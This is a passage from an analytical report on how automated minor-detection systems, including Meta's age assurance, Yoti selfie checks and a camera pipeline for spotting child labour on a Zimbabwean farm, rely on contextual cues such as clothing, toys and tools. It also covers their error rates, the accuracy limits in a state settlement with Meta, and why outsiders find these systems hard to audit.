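The labels should also identify which person is the child. Children in the Wild has one label for the whole image, so a detector gets credit for flagging a photograph of a mother and son even if it missed the son and classified the mother as a minor. A whole-image classifier doesn't indicate which person its prediction refers to, so images of one person test it most clearly.

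Simple random sampling would leave the important groups too small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 5% and 10%, researchers need about 435 adults in each setting. If 1% of the pictures without children in Children in the Wild showed a playground, the researchers would have only about 83 such pictures. They would need to find more, but searching captions for "playground" would repeat the selection problem in the Brazilian test. A safer method would be to have software propose pictures using only the image, then have people check the setting without seeing any detector's answer.

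Some existing collections could provide part of this. Open Images has labels for about 20,000 concepts, but its missing and contradictory labels for people would make the age groups unreliable. The descriptions in #PraCegoVer are more promising because they can cover both setting and clothing. Caetano and colleagues quote one of a boy in front of a school, wearing a uniform of shirt and shorts. Researchers could sort the 1,364 test pictures by descriptions like this and recalculate the error rates without running a new model. The groups would be small, and someone would still have to check the pictures because the writers may have mentioned uniforms more often for children than for adults.

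## Deployed systems and settings where the usual cues are missing

Some companies use contextual cues on purpose. Meta, for example, searches its users' photographs and posts for signs that a user is a child. Evaluating this approach requires knowing how much weight Meta gives each cue and how it corrects mistakes. Systems that look for child labour often lack the usual cues, because working children often appear among adults and tools, without toys.

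### What Meta has said about its cues

In *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* (5 May 2026), Meta explained how it finds users under 13, whom it bars from Instagram and Facebook. Its software searches posts, comments, captions and profile descriptions for clues such as birthday celebrations or mentions of school grades. It also analyses photos and videos, which Meta considers especially useful for accounts with little text.

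Help Net Security's *Meta’s AI will scan height and bone structure to detect under-13 users* quotes Meta's original post, which said the AI looks at "general themes and visual cues, for example height or bone structure". The post, which Meta corrected on 31 July, no longer mentions height or bone structure. In the new text, Meta denies that the AI uses biometric data and says it recognises "general visual patterns" that suggest someone underage is in the photo. In the Associated Press report *Meta’s $18 billion settlement bets on AI*, published on 1 September, Ortutay (2026) still quotes the old wording and wrongly dates the post to the previous year.

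The correction makes it harder to tell which cues the system uses. Bone structure is a maturity cue. Height is at least a property of the body, but a photograph shows it only if something else in the picture gives the scale. "General visual patterns" could include a school uniform or a cake with candles. Meta also compares its AI to a person who spots visual cues that someone is underage, and police analysts who do this professionally mention child-like clothing as one such cue.

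The German broadcaster DW lists photos of birthday parties among the clues. It's unclear from Meta's post whether pictures of parties count or only text about them. A caption such as "finally 12!" gives an age, which a picture of balloons doesn't.

It is also unclear how far Meta's visual analysis extends beyond young children. Meta has a second system for users aged 13 to 17 who gave an adult birthday, which it expanded to Instagram users worldwide on 9 November. The Indian Express' *Meta expands AI-powered age checks on Instagram globally to identify under-18 users* and Mynavi News' *Instagram、AIで利用者の年齢を推定 成人と偽る10代も保護対象に* (2026) both say this system uses visual cues. Meta's post mentions them only for finding under-13s, so these reports may have confused the two systems. Meta told Information Age, a technology news site, that it would extend its visual detection to under-16s in Australia,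 where the legal minimum age is 16.

### What happens to a flagged account

If Meta concludes that a user may be under 13, it deactivates the account and deletes it unless the user proves their age. Meta moves suspected teenagers to Teen Accounts, which are private by default and limit who can message them. Anyone who then tries to change their listed age from under 18 to over 18 needs an identity document or a facial age estimate from Yoti.

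A selfie check is a sensible way to correct mistakes caused by context. Yoti's software estimates age from a new picture of the face, so balloons in an old photograph can't affect the result. A selfie check is less helpful to a woman of 20 who looks 16, because it may repeat the error made with her photographs. She would need to show an identity document, which many people don't want to give to a technology company.

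Even a perfect minor detector could lead to the wrong decision about an account. eWeek's *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data* (2026) points out that the person in a photo may not be the account holder. If a father posts mostly pictures of his eight-year-old, the detector can correctly identify a child in the photos even though the account holder is an adult. Conversely, eSafety found that 54% of 8- to 12-year-olds on social media in Australia were using a parent's or carer's account, where the photos may show only adults.

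Text and behaviour can help Meta tell these cases apart, but they are contextual cues too. According to Ortutay, Meta also considers whom users are friends with, which posts they linger on and when they log in. Someone who is offline during school hours is probably of school age, but many teachers, nurses and factory workers can't use their phones at work either. These mistakes are plausible, but neither Ortutay nor eWeek documents one.

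### Accuracy figures and the settlement

Meta hasn't published error rates for either system. In May, eWeek noted that Meta had given no figures for adults wrongly flagged, children missed or accuracy near the ages of 13, 16 and 18, and hadn't explained whether a person reviews a flag before Meta restricts the account. In November, Mynavi News reported that accuracy and error figures were still missing. Meta said only that it was "encouraged by the results", quoted in Nairametrics' *Meta expands AI age detection globally to protect teens online* (2026).

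Meta reports that it has placed millions of accounts with adult birthdays under teen protections and that by January it had blocked more than 544,000 under-16s in Australia. These counts include any mistaken flags along with the correct ones, so they can't show how accurate the systems are.

On 26 August, Meta (2026) announced a legal settlement with 52 attorneys general of US states and territories, who had accused it of harming young people's mental health. According to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), a federal judge signed it the same day and it took effect the next. Within a year, Meta must apply some form of age check to every Instagram and Facebook user in the participating places and sort them into adults, 13- to 17-year-olds and under-13s.

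The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposes the settlement, reproduces the accuracy requirements in its analysis of the terms (EFF, 2026). The requirements limit "false positives" in NIST's sense of minors accepted as adults, so the table shows these errors as misses.

| Type of age check | Maximum missed, ages 13–15 | Maximum missed, ages 16–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercially available, after one year | 3% | 10% |
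| Meta's own, after one year | 7% | 14% |
| Meta's own, after two years | 5% | 10% |

As EFF notes, there is no limit on how many adults the check can mistake for minors. Suppose 10,000 accounts list adult birthdays, but 500 of them belong to 16- and 17-year-olds. A system that finds 450 of the 500 misses 10%, which just meets the limit. If it also flags 5% of the 9,500 adults, slightly more than half of its flags (475 of 925) are wrong. If it flags 20% of the adults, 1,900 of its 2,350 flags are wrong, and it still meets the limit.

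This gives Meta a reason to use any cue that helps it find teenagers, even one that also catches many adults. But the settlement requires a default limit of two hours a day for teenagers and a block between midnight and 6 am, so Meta also has a commercial reason to avoid mistaking adults for teenagers, since those adults would use its apps less. It is unclear whether this incentive is enough to keep false alarms low.

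A system can also meet an average limit while performing badly for one group. If one in ten 13- to 15-year-olds posted nothing about school or birthdays, and Meta's system missed 40% of them but only 1% of the others, it would miss 4.9% overall, which is within the two-year limit of 5%.

Meta must let people appeal if they believe it has wrongly classified them as minors, and it must decide promptly and explain its decision. An independent auditor will review Meta's compliance with the whole agreement every year for five years and report to the states. The accuracy limits don't apply until August 2027, so the audits can't yet supply the missing figures.

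In OpenAI's test of its Sora classifier, the rates of mistaking minors for adults and adults for minors were both below 3%. Roblox, a gaming platform, uses a video selfie to estimate the age of players who want to chat. According to Ortutay, its chief safety officer said the estimates are accurate within one or two years for people between about 5 and 25. Some users have reported errors, though Ortutay doesn't connect them with dress or setting.

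### Looking for children at work

Nowak cites international estimates that about 138 million children are in child labour, roughly 61% of them in agriculture. Monitoring programmes in the cocoa industry rely mainly on household visits and interviews, and the share of children they identify as working ranges from 0.5% to 26.7% between projects in Côte d'Ivoire alone. Parents also under-report their children's work. A camera system could help even if it made many mistakes, as long as people checked its findings.

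Nowak's pipeline estimates each person's age with two models. A general model makes the first estimate, and if that falls below a cut-off age, the pipeline uses the estimate from a specialist model for young children instead. The cut-off was 20 years in the laboratory. On the farm, the general model tended to return about 27.8 years for small, backlit faces, so children never reached the specialist model, and Nowak raised the cut-off to 32.

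The software then combines the estimates from all the frames in which it saw the person's face. It takes the 25th percentile, a value near the low end, because poor images tend to make people look older to the model. If five frames give 16, 17, 21, 22 and 24 years, the combined age is 17, although the average is 20. In the field version, a formula turns this age into a score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5 × (18 − combined age)))

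The score is 0.5 at a combined age of 18 and rises as the combined age falls. The system sets the score to zero above 21 and files a report only if the score is at least 0.55, which corresponds to a combined age of about 17.6 or less.

On 146,735 validation images from fourteen collections, the model's average error was 2.3 years for ages 4 to 7 and 3.2 years for ages 8 to 12. The error rose to 5.4 years for ages 13 to 16 and 5.8 years for ages 17 and 18, so Nowak advises against relying on the model alone for decisions about the legal working age. The images are mostly ordinary face pictures, so these results don't measure how well the system works on children at work.

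### Films about working children

A test on 19 films comes closer. The films total 26.8 hours and include documentaries about child labour in cocoa growing and mining, as well as feature films. Nowak compared the pipeline with its previous version by counting how many different children each reported.

| Film | Previous version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| *Home Alone* (feature film) | 47 | 43 |
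| *The Gods Must Be Crazy* (feature film) | 3 | 48 |
| *Slavery: A Global Investigation* (documentary) | 6 | 66 |
| *The Dark Side of Chocolate* (documentary) | 3 | 22 |

Nobody counted the children who appear in these films, so the share that either version found is unknown. The new version had both a better person detector and a different age model with larger inputs, and either change would help in crowded, low-resolution documentary scenes. The increase was also large for *The Gods Must Be Crazy*, so the improvement wasn't confined to films about child labour. The results therefore don't establish that the previous version recognised children in an American family home but not in a cocoa field.

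### Seventeen days on a farm

The pilot in Zimbabwe took place at a real workplace, but it measured whether children were present, not whether they were working. The children lived on the same site with a care organisation, whose register listed 16 to 23 of them a day.

The pipeline confirmed a child in only 61 (48%) of the 128 ten-minute segments in which a child was visible with a face that software could detect. The true rate was lower, because this calculation leaves out children whose faces the software never found. The pipeline also often counted one child as several. Even after Nowak improved the matching of repeat sightings, it reported 1.8 to 3.9 times as many children as the register listed.

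Nowak also labelled 58 reports and candidate reports by hand to compare two settings. The current setting found 83% of the children in that sample, and 64% of its flags were correct. A stricter setting found 60%, and 90% of its flags were correct. For every 100 children, the current setting would find 83 and add about 47 false alarms, while the stricter one would find 60 and add about 7. Nowak argues that the child-protection organisation should choose between them, because it knows the consequences of each kind of error.

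Those percentages are uncertain because the sample is small and the faces were hard to judge. Children's faces from the best camera were 22 to 38 pixels across, and people couldn't tell neighbouring age groups apart. Human review is therefore a weak safeguard here, since a reviewer who can't judge the face has to accept the software's estimate or rely on size, clothing and whatever else the crop shows.

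Several of the errors have known causes. Five of the six cameras were poorly positioned and captured a face for fewer than 2% of the people they tracked, compared with 35% to 39% for the sixth. Before Nowak adjusted the software's thresholds, the system missed about 98% of visible children. A bookkeeping fault also kept the label "child" on a person whose recalculated age was 29.3. None of these problems involves toys or clothing, and a system with such problems could miss most children even if it had learned no shortcut.

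Nowak measured the influence of something other than the person by switching a camera setting that brightens dark areas on and off every twenty minutes. With the setting on, the software found more faces and estimated lower ages. After adjustment for brightness and face size, the estimates were still 0.8 to 1.8 years lower. Nowak attributes the increase in child faces partly to real children the system had previously missed and partly to the lower estimates, but couldn't separate the two. A drop of 1.8 years would bring an adult with a combined age of 19 down to 17.2, low enough to trigger a report.

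An earlier test had compared one period with the setting off to a later one with it on, and image sharpness seemed to fall by 62%. Most of that apparent drop was due to evening light. The twenty-minute switching test reduced this problem and put the real change at 6%. A comparison between children in a field and children in a yard could mislead in the same way if researchers filmed one group at noon and the other at dusk.

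### Why tools could hide a child

In the earlier school uniform calculation, the absence of a uniform only slightly lowered the probability that someone was a minor. The presence of a tool could lower it much more, because tools are positive evidence of an adult. Suppose that 4% of the adults in a detector's training pictures hold a farm tool but only 0.2% of the children do. Holding a tool then divides the odds that someone is a minor by 20.

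Take a girl of 13 whose facial features are 20 times as common among minors as among adults. With the same share of children as before, 16.9%, the result is:

odds from the face = (0.169 / 0.831) × 20 ≈ 4.1, or 80%

odds with a hoe in her hand = 4.1 / 20 ≈ 0.20, or 17%

A detector with a 50% threshold flags her without the hoe and misses her with it. On a farm where children carry hoes as often as adults do, the hoe is not evidence of age, so the estimate should be 80% in both cases. The effect would be worse for a child with her back to the camera, since the detector would have little other evidence of her age.

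Nowak did not measure how the pipeline performs when the usual cues are missing. The pipeline crops out most of the scene, so a missing playground should matter less than it would to a whole-image classifier, but work clothes and a hoe can remain in the body crop. The pipeline also ignores age estimates made without a face, which limits how far clothes alone can affect a report. When a face is present, the model still combines it with the body, and Nowak doesn't report results without the body crop.

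The same children appear day after day in footage from such a pilot, so researchers could test the bucket's effect directly by comparing age estimates for a child carrying a bucket and the same child empty-handed, under the same light and at the same distance. They would have to match the children by hand, because the software does not link a new sighting to an earlier one if the estimated ages differ by more than five years. It would therefore discard the pairs in which the bucket had the largest effect.

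Software that learns to label whole pictures "child labour" could make the opposite mistake. If most of its positive examples showed brick kilns or cocoa sacks, it might flag adult workers beside them. Nowak mentions NoWorKids, an earlier commercial service that analyses body measurements in drone and camera images of farm fields. NoWorKids publishes no accuracy figures, so buyers can't tell whether it makes either mistake.

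### What outsiders cannot learn

Kireev and colleagues could test Amazon's age estimator because Amazon sells access to it. Meta gives outsiders no comparable access to its system, so they can't submit two versions of a photograph, one with a birthday cake and one without, and compare the scores. At most, they can see that Meta restricted an account, possibly because of a caption, a friend's age or the hours at which the user logs in.

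An adult wrongly flagged as a minor has good reason to appeal after losing access in the evening, but a 15-year-old whom the system takes for an adult has no reason to complain. Even if Meta published the number of successful appeals, readers would learn only the minimum number of adults wrongly flagged and almost nothing about missed teenagers. The explanations Meta must give people who appeal could be more informative if they name the kind of evidence used as well as the conclusion.

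Nowak published the thresholds, failures and daily counts but withheld the farm's name to protect the children there. Another team can check the reasoning but can't repeat the measurements at the farm.

An auditor with access to Meta's system could turn off the image analysis for accounts whose owners have proved their age, run the system again and count the flags that disappear. Comparing adults who post pictures of their children with adults who don't would show whether parents are more likely to lose their accounts. The settlement's accuracy limits don't require either test. They cap the share of minors the system may miss in each age group, and an auditor could confirm that Meta meets those caps without finding out what the system responds to in a photograph.
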